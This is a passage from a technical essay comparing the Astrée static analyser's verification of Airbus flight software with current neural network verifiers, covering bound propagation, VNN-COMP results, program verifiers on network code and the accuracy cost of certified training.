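Interval arithmetic cannot bound the filter's output. If the previous two outputs lie in [−M, M], it puts the next one between −(2.2M + 1) and 2.2M + 1. This range is always wider than [−M, M] because the filter's coefficients have absolute values of 1.5 and 0.7, which sum to more than 1, so no threshold holds. The filter is nevertheless stable, since the two terms partly cancel. To account for this cancellation, the analyser must track how two successive outputs are related.

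Let X be the latest output and Y the one before it, and define

$$Q(X,Y) = X^2 - 1.5XY + 0.7Y^2.$$

Q is positive unless X and Y are both zero, because 1.5² is less than 4 × 0.7. The points with Q(X, Y) ≤ k therefore fill an ellipse. Now run the filter for one step without input. The new output is Z = 1.5X − 0.7Y, and the pair (X, Y) becomes (Z, X). Substituting,

$$\begin{aligned}
Q(Z,X) &= Z(Z-1.5X) + 0.7X^2\\
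&= (1.5X-0.7Y)(-0.7Y) + 0.7X^2\\
&= 0.7\,(X^2-1.5XY+0.7Y^2)\\
&= 0.7\,Q(X,Y).
\end{aligned}$$

So each step without input multiplies Q by 0.7. The square root of Q behaves like a length, and a step without input multiplies this length by √0.7, or about 0.837. An input x can then add at most √Q(x, 0) = |x|, which is at most 1. If Q was at most k before the step, afterwards it is at most

$$\left(\sqrt{0.7k}+1\right)^2.$$

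This is no larger than k as long as

$$k \ge \left(\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{0.7}}\right)^2 \approx 37.5.$$

With k = 37.5, a filter that starts inside the ellipse can never leave it. Feret's program sometimes resets the filter by setting both stored outputs to the current input. After a reset, Q is at most 0.2, which is well inside the ellipse.

The ellipse also limits the output. For a given X, Q is smallest when Y = 1.5X/1.4, where it equals about 0.196X². Since Q is at most 37.5, |X| is at most about 13.8. The true maximum for a filter that starts from zero is about 9.3, found by adding up the absolute values of its response to a single input of 1. The ellipse's bound is about 50% too high, but this hardly matters because the largest single-precision number is around 3.4 × 10³⁸.

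Astrée reads the coefficients 1.5 and 0.7 from the program and searches for k with thresholds, as it does for the limits of an interval. It then passes the bound on X to the interval domain, which checks for overflow. To account for rounding, it uses a shrinking factor slightly larger than √0.7, by around a millionth for this filter in single precision. The same method works for any pair of coefficients for which the filter is stable and Q describes an ellipse.

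Most real filters also use earlier inputs, whose effects can partly cancel. Kästner and colleagues give an example with the same coefficients, 1.5 and 0.7, that also adds 0.5 times the current input, subtracts 0.7 times the previous one, and adds 0.4 times the one before that. The inputs stay between 0 and 350, so the sum of these three terms never exceeds 315 in absolute value. Treating that sum as one unknown input and scaling up the bound of 13.8 would give a bound of about 4,350. Astrée computes a bound of 1,418 because an expanded version of the domain tracks the exact contribution of the most recent inputs and uses the ellipse only for the rest.

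Feret tested both versions on three programs from one family. Each cell gives the number of false alarms and the analysis time.

| Lines of C | No filter domain | Simple filter domain | Expanded filter domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 574, 1 h 02 min | 3, 53 min | 0, 47 min |
| 216,000 | 207, 8 h 23 min | 0, 6 h 25 min | 0, 4 h 08 min |
| 379,000 | 790, 11 h 34 min | 0, 30 h 26 min | 0, 10 h 14 min |

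This is the clearest evidence of what a single domain contributed, since nothing else in the analyser changed. The expanded domain also made the analysis faster on all three programs. Each pass took more work, but the bounds settled after far fewer passes.

### Why the developers did not automate refinement

When a proof failed, other verification tools of the time examined the failure, added a new fact to rule it out, and tried again. Astrée's developers considered this approach but decided against it, and the filter shows why. Adding facts one at a time tends to exclude individual states, whereas the proof needs a compact description of infinitely many states at once. One could surround the ellipse with many straight lines, but Bertrane and colleagues say that choosing the lines is almost as hard as discovering the ellipse.

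Blanchet and colleagues found the ellipse by looking at typical pieces of code for which Astrée had no bounds and working out by hand what stayed constant. They then wrote the general domain, and Astrée applied it automatically to filters that nobody had inspected, so human insight was needed only once per kind of filter. Roux, Jobredeaux and colleagues later extended the idea in *A Generic Ellipsoid Abstract Domain for Linear Time Invariant Systems*, designing an ellipse-based domain for linear control systems in general.

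### What the developers credit for the scaling

Cousot and colleagues attribute Astrée's speed to domains whose operations run in little more than linear time, and to a method of analyzing the program that works locally and makes the analysis of loops converge quickly. Packing and the way Astrée stores its intervals are two examples.

In a naive interval analysis, the total time grows with the square of program length. The analyser compares every variable in the program whenever two branches rejoin, and both the number of variables and the number of branches grow with program length. Most branches change only a few variables, so Astrée stores the intervals in a tree and lets the two branches share every part that neither has changed. It can then skip the shared parts when it merges the branches. On a 10,000-line program this made the analysis seven times faster, and Blanchet and colleagues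 thought Astrée could not have analysed the larger programs without it.

Memory was a similar problem. Astrée analyses a function again at each place that calls it, which creates millions of distinct points in the program, too many to store a description for each. Astrée instead follows the program much as a computer would run it, and keeps a description only for the current point and for each loop or conditional around it, usually about a dozen in all.

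Cousot and colleagues credit Astrée's precision to domains and widenings designed for the application, an architecture that makes it easy to add more, and "capable and determined end-users". These are the developers' own judgements. Apart from the filter measurements and a few timings, they did not test the choices separately, which would be hard because the domains depend on each other. For example, the filter domain needs intervals for its inputs and linearisation for its rounding errors.

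### The conditions for Astrée's success

The techniques worked under a fairly demanding set of conditions:

- The target was one family of programs. Cousot and colleagues report typically less than one alarm per 5,000 lines within the family before any tuning, but there are infinitely many programs outside it on which Astrée raises false alarms. Bertrane and colleagues say that it can analyse many programs but cannot analyse most of them precisely and efficiently.
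- A code generator wrote most of the software in a regular style. The programs consist of many copies of a few dozen small blocks, generally under ten lines each, so a remedy for one block worked throughout the program and usually in the next program as well.
- The coding rules were restrictive. The programs do not use recursion or allocate memory while running, so Astrée can list every variable and every chain of function calls in advance. It does not need the costly methods that analyse data structures of unknown size.
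- The property was fixed from the start, and the C language supplied most of its definition. Cousot and colleagues call this essential, because a written specification is often as large and as hard to maintain as the program. It also told the developers what they could ignore. They did not track exactly how rounding errors accumulate, for instance, because a rough bound is enough to exclude overflow.
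- The developers could draw on existing mathematics. Control engineers design filters to be stable, so there was a reason for the outputs to stay bounded, and the task was to find a form of that reason that an analyser could check.
- Users could adjust the analysis. By 2010 Astrée had 148 command-line options and 32 kinds of directive. The developers left simple choices such as thresholds to users, who could often find suitable values in the program's documentation, and automated harder ones such as packing.

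Some features of the software made it harder to analyse. The code generator scattered related calculations across the program and often stored a test's result in a variable that was used much later. It also produced no modules that Astrée could analyse separately. Astrée's developers could not ask Airbus to change the code, and they had no access to the high-level design it was generated from. Even under mostly favourable conditions, Astrée took four or five researchers about seven years to build and came to 92,000 lines of code.

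## What neural network verifiers can prove today

Astrée's octagons are of little use on neural networks. An octagon relates two variables at a time, but a neuron may compute a weighted sum of hundreds. Octagons are as imprecise as plain intervals on such sums and take more computation, according to Singh and colleagues. Researchers therefore designed new abstract domains for networks, much as Astrée's developers designed one for filters. The most widely used domains represent weighted sums exactly and lose precision only at ReLUs and other nonlinear functions.

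Most current verifiers build on bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs by passing bounds through its layers. The methods differ mainly in the form of the bounds, and a very small network can illustrate the advantages of each form.

### A network with one difficult neuron

Singh and colleagues use a network with two inputs, $x_1$ in [0, 0.6] and $x_2$ in [0.1, 0.7]. These are all the points within 0.3 of (0.3, 0.4) in the maximum norm. The first layer computes

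$$a = x_1 + x_2, \qquad b = x_1 - x_2,$$

and the rest of the network turns these into a score for each of two classes:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b) + 0.5, \qquad t = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b) - 1.$$

At (0.3, 0.4) the scores are s = 1.2 and t = 0.4, so the network outputs the first class. It is locally robust there if s exceeds t at every point in the square.

The sum a lies in [0.1, 1.3], so it is always positive and its ReLU passes it through unchanged. Such a neuron is called stable. The difference b lies in [−0.7, 0.5], so its ReLU is active for some inputs and inactive for others. This unstable neuron is the only source of difficulty. We call its output r.

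Plain intervals put r in [0, 0.5], s in [0.6, 2.3] and t in [−1.3, 1.6]. The ranges of s and t overlap, so comparing them proves nothing. Bounding the difference directly works better, because

$$s - t = 1.5 - a + 2r$$

is at least 1.5 − 1.3 + 0 = 0.2, which proves robustness. Intervals still overestimate s, whose true maximum is 1.8, because they ignore how a and r depend on each other.

Zonotopes keep track of such dependencies. A zonotope describes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared noise terms, each of which lies between −1 and 1. Here $x_1 = 0.3 + 0.3e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.4 + 0.3e_2$, which gives

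$$a = 0.7 + 0.3e_1 + 0.3e_2, \qquad b = -0.1 + 0.3e_1 - 0.3e_2.$$

In the sum a + b the two $e_2$ terms cancel, leaving $0.6 + 0.6e_1$, or [0, 1.2], which is exactly right.

### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

A ReLU bends at zero, so neither a zonotope nor any other set of linear expressions can follow it exactly. Verifiers replace it with a relaxation, a pair of simpler bounds that enclose it. If the input b lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

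$$\alpha b \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(b) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(b-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph. For the unstable neuron, with l = −0.7 and u = 0.5, this becomes

$$\alpha b \;\le\; r \;\le\; \tfrac{5}{12}\,b + \tfrac{7}{24}.$$

The upper bound is exact at both ends and worst at b = 0, where it allows r to be 0.29 although the true value is 0.

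In the usual zonotope method the two lines are parallel, so both have slope 5/12. Two closely related methods, CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), let the slopes differ, and Singh and colleagues treat them as a single abstract domain. Both work backwards from the output and replace each neuron by its linear bound until only the inputs remain. For s this gives

$$s \;\le\; a + \tfrac{5}{12}\,b + \tfrac{19}{24} \;=\; \tfrac{17}{12}\,x_1 + \tfrac{7}{12}\,x_2 + \tfrac{19}{24} \;\le\; 2.05.$$

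Part of $x_2$ has cancelled between a and b, and the bound is now 2.05, halfway between the interval result of 2.3 and the true maximum of 1.8. The zonotope gives the same bound.

The work for each neuron grows with the square of the layer width and in proportion to the number of layers. It is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. Star sets, another domain, keep both of the tightest lower lines (r ≥ 0 and r ≥ b), but a verifier must then solve linear programs to get bounds, which takes more computation.

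### Optimising the slopes

The choice of the slope α can determine whether a proof succeeds. Substituting the lower line into s − t gives 1.5 − a + 2αb, and the minimum of this expression over the square depends heavily on α.

| Slope α of the lower line | Guaranteed lower bound on s − t |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 5/12, as in the zonotope | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.2 |

A slope of 1 fails to prove robustness, while a slope of 0 gives the exact minimum. DeepPoly and CROWN usually choose the slope that leaves the smaller area between the two lines, which here is 0. But in a deep network, no such rule is best for every neuron and every property. A later version, α-CROWN, starts with initial slopes and improves them by gradient ascent, essentially the method used to train networks. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without risking a false proof.

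### Branch and bound

Suppose the specification says that s never exceeds 1.9. This is true, but the linear bound of 2.05 cannot prove it, and changing α does not help because only the upper line matters here. A verifier can instead split the unstable neuron into its two cases:

- If b ≥ 0, then r = b, so $s = 2x_1 + 0.5$, which is at most 1.7.
- If b ≤ 0, then r = 0, so $s = x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$, which is at most 1.8.

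Both cases satisfy the specification, which completes the proof. This method is called branch and bound. When a case remains unproved, the verifier splits another neuron inside it, and it also searches for inputs that violate the specification. The method can be complete because a ReLU network has a finite number of neurons to split.

Each split also provides information about the inputs. In the case b ≥ 0, for example, $x_1$ must be at least $x_2$. If the verifier ignores this and bounds $s - t = 1.5 + x_1 - 3x_2$ over the whole square, it gets −0.6, at a point that does not belong to the case at all. The method β-CROWN (2021) uses the extra fact by subtracting a multiple of it:

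$$s - t \;\ge\; 1.5 + x_1 - 3x_2 - \beta\,(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

This bound is valid because $x_1 - x_2$ is never negative in this case. With β = 3, the right-hand side becomes $1.5 - 2x_1$, which is at least 0.3, the exact minimum for the case. Earlier verifiers often called a linear-programming solver for each case, whereas β-CROWN does the whole calculation by bound propagation and optimises β together with the slopes.

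A verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Halving every range creates 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Input splitting is therefore effective mainly when few inputs vary.

### What came from abstract interpretation

Intervals, zonotopes and the linear bounds of DeepPoly are all abstract domains in the Cousots' sense, and their soundness argument is the same as Astrée's. Program analysts used zonotopes before anyone applied them to networks. Singh and colleagues also cite 2010 work by Pulina and Tacchella for using intervals on networks, eight years before the paper by Gehr and colleagues that Urban credits as the first.

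Other parts of these verifiers have different origins. Branch and bound is a standard optimisation technique, and the search for good slopes uses methods from machine learning. Reluplex, the 2017 verifier that Katz and colleagues built for the collision-avoidance networks, extended a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. The strongest current tools combine several of these approaches.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

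Reluplex solved the verification problem exactly, which made it slow. A year later AI2, by Gehr and colleagues, instead used abstract domains to approximate the behavior of image classifiers, which left some true properties unproved. Most of the later progress came from making approximate bounds tighter and faster to compute, then using them inside an exact search.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has measured this progress on common hardware since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., November 2026) covered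 thirteen tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances.

Verifiers can be compared across the whole period on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of 186 instances built from 45 collision-avoidance networks and ten properties. Reluplex took between seconds and days on the instances it finished, and it did not finish some of them. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and many of the proofs took the winning tool about two seconds. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but better algorithms must account for much of it, because there are far too many possible cases to search with faster hardware alone.

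α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described above with several refinements, won in both years. On the regular track in 2026, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It left 208 open and got one wrong. It also settled all 245 instances on the extended track, which holds the benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include. Vibecheck, a verifier built with an AI coding tool, came second, settling 3,108 instances on the regular track.

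SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives some idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU and solved nothing on several benchmarks.

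The following results for α,β-CROWN cover a range of network sizes and properties. The third column gives the number of inputs that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4 thousand | 30 | Same class throughout a box of sentence encodings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13 thousand | 5 | Suitable advice over ranges of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
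| Vision transformers | 68–76 thousand | 3,072 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17 thousand–67 million | 2 | Output above or below a threshold | 20 | 12 | 0 |
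| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1–150,528 | Local robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |

All eight benchmarks were on the regular track. One table in the report lists the vision transformers, the traffic signs and VGG16 on the extended track, but its labels match the 2025 split and were probably left over from that year. The detailed results match the report's other benchmark table.

Image classifiers account for 200 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to settle correctly. Most of the other instances with many inputs also involve images, and almost all the image properties are local. The competition also includes broader properties, such as requirements on two runs of a network or on every state of a small control system, but most of the networks involved are small.

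The sentence classifiers are the networks in the table closest to language models. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical questions. A separate language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the verifier then checks a box that contains the encodings of several rewordings. A proof therefore covers the 4,000-parameter classifier but not the language model that produced the encodings. More than 60% of the properties were false, although the box may also contain points that correspond to no real sentence.

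### How far to trust the answers

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for a proof. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If it doesn't, the organisers accept the proof. A mistaken proof can therefore go unnoticed if no competitor finds an input that violates the property.

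On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool did better than that. ACT may have found a better method, but it also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks and settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. The transformer benchmark excludes images with known counterexamples, so it is poorly suited to exposing false proofs. I would treat the 77 instances that α,β-CROWN left open as unresolved until someone reproduces ACT's result.

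Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Rounding would remain a problem. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules on it by no longer accepting counterexamples that lie slightly outside the permitted inputs, since these could make a true property appear false.

### Why parameter counts mislead

α,β-CROWN proved all of the properties for VGG16, the largest network in the table, but only 62% of those for the vision transformers, even though VGG16 has roughly 1,900 times as many parameters. Some of the VGG16 properties change a single pixel, so most neurons vary very little or not at all, and few are unstable. Other VGG16 properties let all 150,528 input values vary, but their difficulty still depends on how far each value can move.

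The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the square of inputs into small pieces until the bounds are tight. They are also less complex than their parameter count suggests, because their designer rewrote them as ordinary fully connected networks to work with standard tools, which filled the weight matrices with zeros.

The vision transformers are small, but every value in the image can vary, and the networks multiply varying quantities together and apply exponentials. These operations are harder to bound than a ReLU, and each needs its own relaxation. The networks had to be simplified considerably for the benchmark. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, use an easier replacement for one standard component, and reach about 60% accuracy on a ten-class task. The property allows each colour value to change by only 1/255 of its full range. Newer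 methods for transformers go further than this benchmark, but these operations remain hard to bound.

The traffic-sign networks pose a different obstacle because they round many of their internal values to +1 or −1, so an arbitrarily small change can flip a value from one to the other. The winning tool found 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any property.

Even networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called Relusplitter makes more of a network's neurons unstable without changing its outputs. The top two tools still settled all 120 instances in the Relusplitter benchmark, but several others did not. Training also affects difficulty because it determines how many neurons are unstable and how far errors spread. Yet even in a benchmark of networks trained to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN left 22 of 60 instances unsettled.

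The success rates on the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks probably understate how often a proof would succeed on a random image, because both benchmarks exclude properties that plain CROWN, or a method much like it, could already prove. The rates also depend on the time limit, which was 100 seconds for both.

### Program verifiers on neural network code

A neural network runs as ordinary software, so one could check its source code with a general program verifier instead of a specialised tool. This would also cover rounding, which most network verifiers ignore. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of why rounding matters. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and the slightly larger input 15.000003 gives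 about 0.9374999, so a proof that the exact function never decreases does not hold for the code.

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test how well program verifiers handle such code. It contains 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property to be checked is true for about half of the programs and false for the rest. They ran eight verifiers, each with 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest.

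The averages hide large differences. CBMC gave 371 correct answers, far more than any other tool, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC came second with 162 correct answers and none wrong. Success fell quickly with size:

| Type of task | Correct, averaged over the eight tools |
|---|---|
| Single network layers | 42% |
| Activation functions | 25% |
| Mathematical functions | 16% |
| Complete networks made for the benchmark | 6–10% |
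| Reinforcement-learning networks from VNN-COMP | 3% |
| Probability-density networks from VNN-COMP | 0% |

The last two rows come closest to a direct comparison of network verifiers and program verifiers. Manino and colleagues took these networks and properties from the 2022 competition, where network verifiers had already supplied the answers, and translated them into C. The program verifiers had a harder task because they also had to handle rounding and the details of C. Still, the networks have only 64 to 512 neurons, and only one of the eight tools, CBMC, solved any of them.

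Many of the wrong answers came from calls to the standard mathematical library, whose behaviour the verifiers did not model correctly. Supplying the source code of one such library removed almost all the wrong answers that CBMC and Pinaka, another tool, gave on these tasks. The number of correct answers did not noticeably increase, because the verifiers now had more code to analyse.

Progress since then has been uneven. Manino and colleagues ran successive versions of ESBMC on the benchmark. The 2024 version solved 162 tasks and the 2025 version solved 231, though with ten wrong answers. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114.

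Astrée was not among the eight tools, and none of them had been adapted to neural networks as Astrée was to flight-control code. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a specialised program analyser could do. They do show that success on ordinary software has not automatically carried over to neural networks, even ones much smaller than those in VNN-COMP. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt the network verifiers' linear bounds and branch-and-bound search to floating-point arithmetic.

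## The view that the history will repeat

One encouraging reading of the Astrée record is that neural network verifiers are roughly where program analysers were around 2000, with a sound theory and good results on small cases, but not yet adapted to the systems that matter most. Few authors make this comparison directly, so the reading combines claims from several of them with inferences from the record.

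### A verdict that Astrée overturned

Miné says Astrée's results on Airbus's flight-control software disproved the view, sometimes held, that sound, scalable analysers were too imprecise to be useful for verification. Astrée's developers kept refining the analyser until the false alarms were gone. Miné adds that, in theory, the right abstract domain can establish any given safety property of a given program. A failed proof of a true property may therefore mean only that nobody has found a suitable domain yet.

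Network verifiers have had one success of this kind, on the collision-avoidance properties that Reluplex once took days to check or could not check at all. An optimist could compare this with the proof by Astrée's developers that a small avionics program was free of run-time errors, which they completed before moving on to the A340's software.

The comparison is weaker in one respect because network properties are often false, whereas Astrée's developers could presume that every alarm on the A340 program was a false alarm and keep improving the analyser. On the regular track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN refuted more than a third of the properties it settled, although some benchmarks include false properties on purpose. No abstract domain can prove a false property, so in these cases the network has to change.

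### Training a network to be provable

Airbus's coding rules made flight software much easier to analyse, but Astrée's developers had to analyse the code as it was written. Network developers have more freedom because they can train a network to be easier to verify.

Certified training does this by running a simple verifier at every training step. Take an image with correct class c. For each rival class j, the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound $m_j$ on the difference between the two scores, $f_c - f_j$, over all permitted changes to the image. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

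$$L = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{-m_j}\Bigr).$$

If every $m_j$ is positive, the network is provably robust at that image. In the small network with scores s and t, the verifier guaranteed a difference of at least 0.2, which gives a loss of about 0.60. Weights that raised the guarantee to 2 would reduce the loss to about 0.13.

This kind of training can change how a network computes its answer even where the answer stays the same. In an earlier example, $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and interval analysis put their sum in [−4, 4], although the true range is [−2, 2] because the $x_2$ terms cancel. A network with $y_1 = y_2 = x_1$ computes the same sum without any cancellation, and interval analysis gives exactly [−2, 2]. Certified training favours weights like these. However, Singh and colleagues warn that an imprecise verifier may constrain the network too much and significantly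 reduce its accuracy.

One might expect tighter bounds to solve this, but in practice plain intervals train better networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work that blames the tighter bounds for making the loss discontinuous and hard to minimise. The best current methods keep the intervals but give them less weight:

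$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-w)\,L_{\text{attack}} + w\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on the most damaging altered image that a search can find. It can underestimate the worst-case loss because the search may miss a worse image, while $L_{\text{interval}}$ can overestimate it. The mixture of the two is not a guaranteed bound, but this does not affect soundness because a full verifier checks the finished network separately.

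The value of w controls the trade-off. When Melis and colleagues reduced it on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, standard accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once w became too small.

### What provability costs in accuracy

For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with these methods and ran α,β-CROWN on each, using 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. Standard accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proves that no permitted change alters the classification. A radius of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to two steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

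| Images and radius | Network | Standard | Certified | Timed out | Correct but not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
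| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. The calculation assumes that the verifier quickly rejects misclassified images, and so times out only on images the network classifies correctly.

At 2/255, a faster verifier could reverse the ranking of the two networks. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if all its timed-out properties are true, it is robust on 74.61% of images, against at most 72.62% for the normal one. At 8/255, even a perfect verifier would add less than 1.4 percentage points, because the networks change their answers on about a fifth of all images, which only better training can fix.

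Melis and colleagues measure the downside of certified training more directly, because they trained the same architecture in two ways. Adversarial training minimises only the attack loss, while certified training adds the interval term.

| Images and radius | Adversarial: standard | Certified training: standard | Certified training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
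| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

The verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images it tried on each adversarially trained network, even with 1,000 seconds per image. Certified training therefore lets the verifier prove robustness for many images instead of almost none. It barely raises the error rate on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, the error rate rises from 11% to 21%. The comparison probably understates the full loss of accuracy, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy too.

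At a perturbation of 2/255, the certified CIFAR-10 network also resisted strong attacks on slightly fewer images than the network without proofs, 68.39% compared with 72.41%. A user who cared only about known attacks might reasonably prefer the network without proofs.

Progress has depended heavily on the size of the permitted change. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, list a 2021 method that reached 52.85% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255 and 34.97% at 8/255. The competition networks improved certified accuracy by 13 percentage points at 2/255 but by only half a point at 8/255, although standard accuracy at 8/255 rose by about eight points. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that certified training has stalled at larger radii.

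Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the same images they use for the final test. Tuning on separate images almost always gave worse results, so published figures in this field are probably somewhat optimistic.

Changing the architecture is another option, and it resembles a coding rule more closely. SortNet, which limits how fast the output can change with the input, reached 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, better than any of the ReLU networks that Melis and colleagues compared. But at 2/255 it reached 56.94%, well below the best ReLU networks.

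### Whether a general model could bear the cost

Airbus's coding rules restrict how engineers write a program without preventing the finished program from doing its job, whereas certified training makes the network worse at its job. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, and it makes the analogy less reassuring.

For a narrow component, an aircraft maker might still accept a slightly less accurate network in exchange for a guarantee, particularly if the network has a few meaningful inputs and the task is as easy for it as digit recognition. Singh and colleagues also suggest that a safety standard could require a network to satisfy only a large fraction of its specifications. A certified accuracy of 66% might have some value under such a standard, though it is far from Astrée's zero alarms.

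A general model is harder to sell on these terms. People use one model for programming, medical questions and much else, so a loss of accuracy would affect every use, including those where nobody needs a proof. If the CIFAR-10 results carried over, the model would make nearly twice as many errors in return for a guarantee about small changes to its inputs. A developer with competitors seems unlikely to accept this, but it might if regulators required the guarantee or if the guarantee covered something much more valuable than local robustness.

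It is unknown whether the results would carry over to language models, which have different inputs and architectures from the small image classifiers that make up both tables. Larger models might have enough spare capacity to be both accurate and provable. The competition results give this idea only modest support, because widening the network raised standard accuracy in all three settings but certified accuracy only on TinyImageNet.

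Certified training may also affect what a network learns. Singh and colleagues found that robustness proofs for ordinary networks relied on internal features with no sensible connection to the object in the image. Certified training removed these features but also lost some meaningful ones. Methods that combined certified training with adversarial training kept more of the meaningful features, which suggests that part of the accuracy loss comes from the training method and could shrink.

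### Airbus's braking-distance networks

The case for a repeat also rests on the people involved. Urban works at Inria and the École Normale Supérieure, where Astrée began. Airbus partly supported *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), which Urban wrote with Miné. Urban's talk on braking distance is about an Airbus application in which a neural network replaces a calculation that takes more computing time and power.

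The worked example is the toy network with six inputs and twelve ReLUs that advises a pilot to land or go around. Its last layer in effect subtracts an estimated braking distance from the runway length and advises landing if the result is positive. Besides the landing property described earlier, Urban checks a hypersafety property, which compares two runs of the network. This property requires that the advice never depend on one chosen input, apparently altitude, judging by the order of the labels.

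To check this, the analyser divides the input space into boxes and pushes each one forward through the network. A box needs no more work if the advice is the same throughout. Otherwise, the analyser splits the box if too many ReLUs remain undecided and keeps it if not. It then works backwards from each possible piece of advice to the inputs that could produce it, and looks for two inputs that differ only in altitude but lead to different advice.

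With a runway length of 1,864, Urban's analysis finds such a pair of inputs. Running the network on both gives a braking distance of about 1,656 at the lowest altitude and 1,864.2 at the highest, just beyond the end of the runway. The alarm is genuine, but real braking distance may well depend on altitude, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of a fault.

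Urban compares several abstract domains on this task. In the results below, the analysis allows boxes with sides as short as 0.5 and up to six undecided ReLUs.

| Abstract domain | Share of input space analysed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 84.4% | 64.67 s |
| Intervals with symbolic expressions | 89.9% | 40.90 s |
| DeepPoly | 100% | 2.65 s |
| DeepPoly, choosing splits by each input's influence | 100% | 1.63 s |

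The more precise domain was also much faster, because it left fewer boxes to split. Feret's expanded filter domain had the same advantage in Astrée. The effects of further tuning were less predictable. In one case, DeepPoly computed a wider range for an output after splitting the inputs than it had for the whole input space. Astrée's developers used to trace and repair this sort of problem by hand.

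Verifying a network with twelve ReLUs cannot show that the method will scale. The closest equivalent to the A340 result would be a proof about a complete network that Airbus intends to fly. Such a network could be a good target because its inputs are physical quantities and engineers can state what its output should be.

### Aviation rules for machine learning

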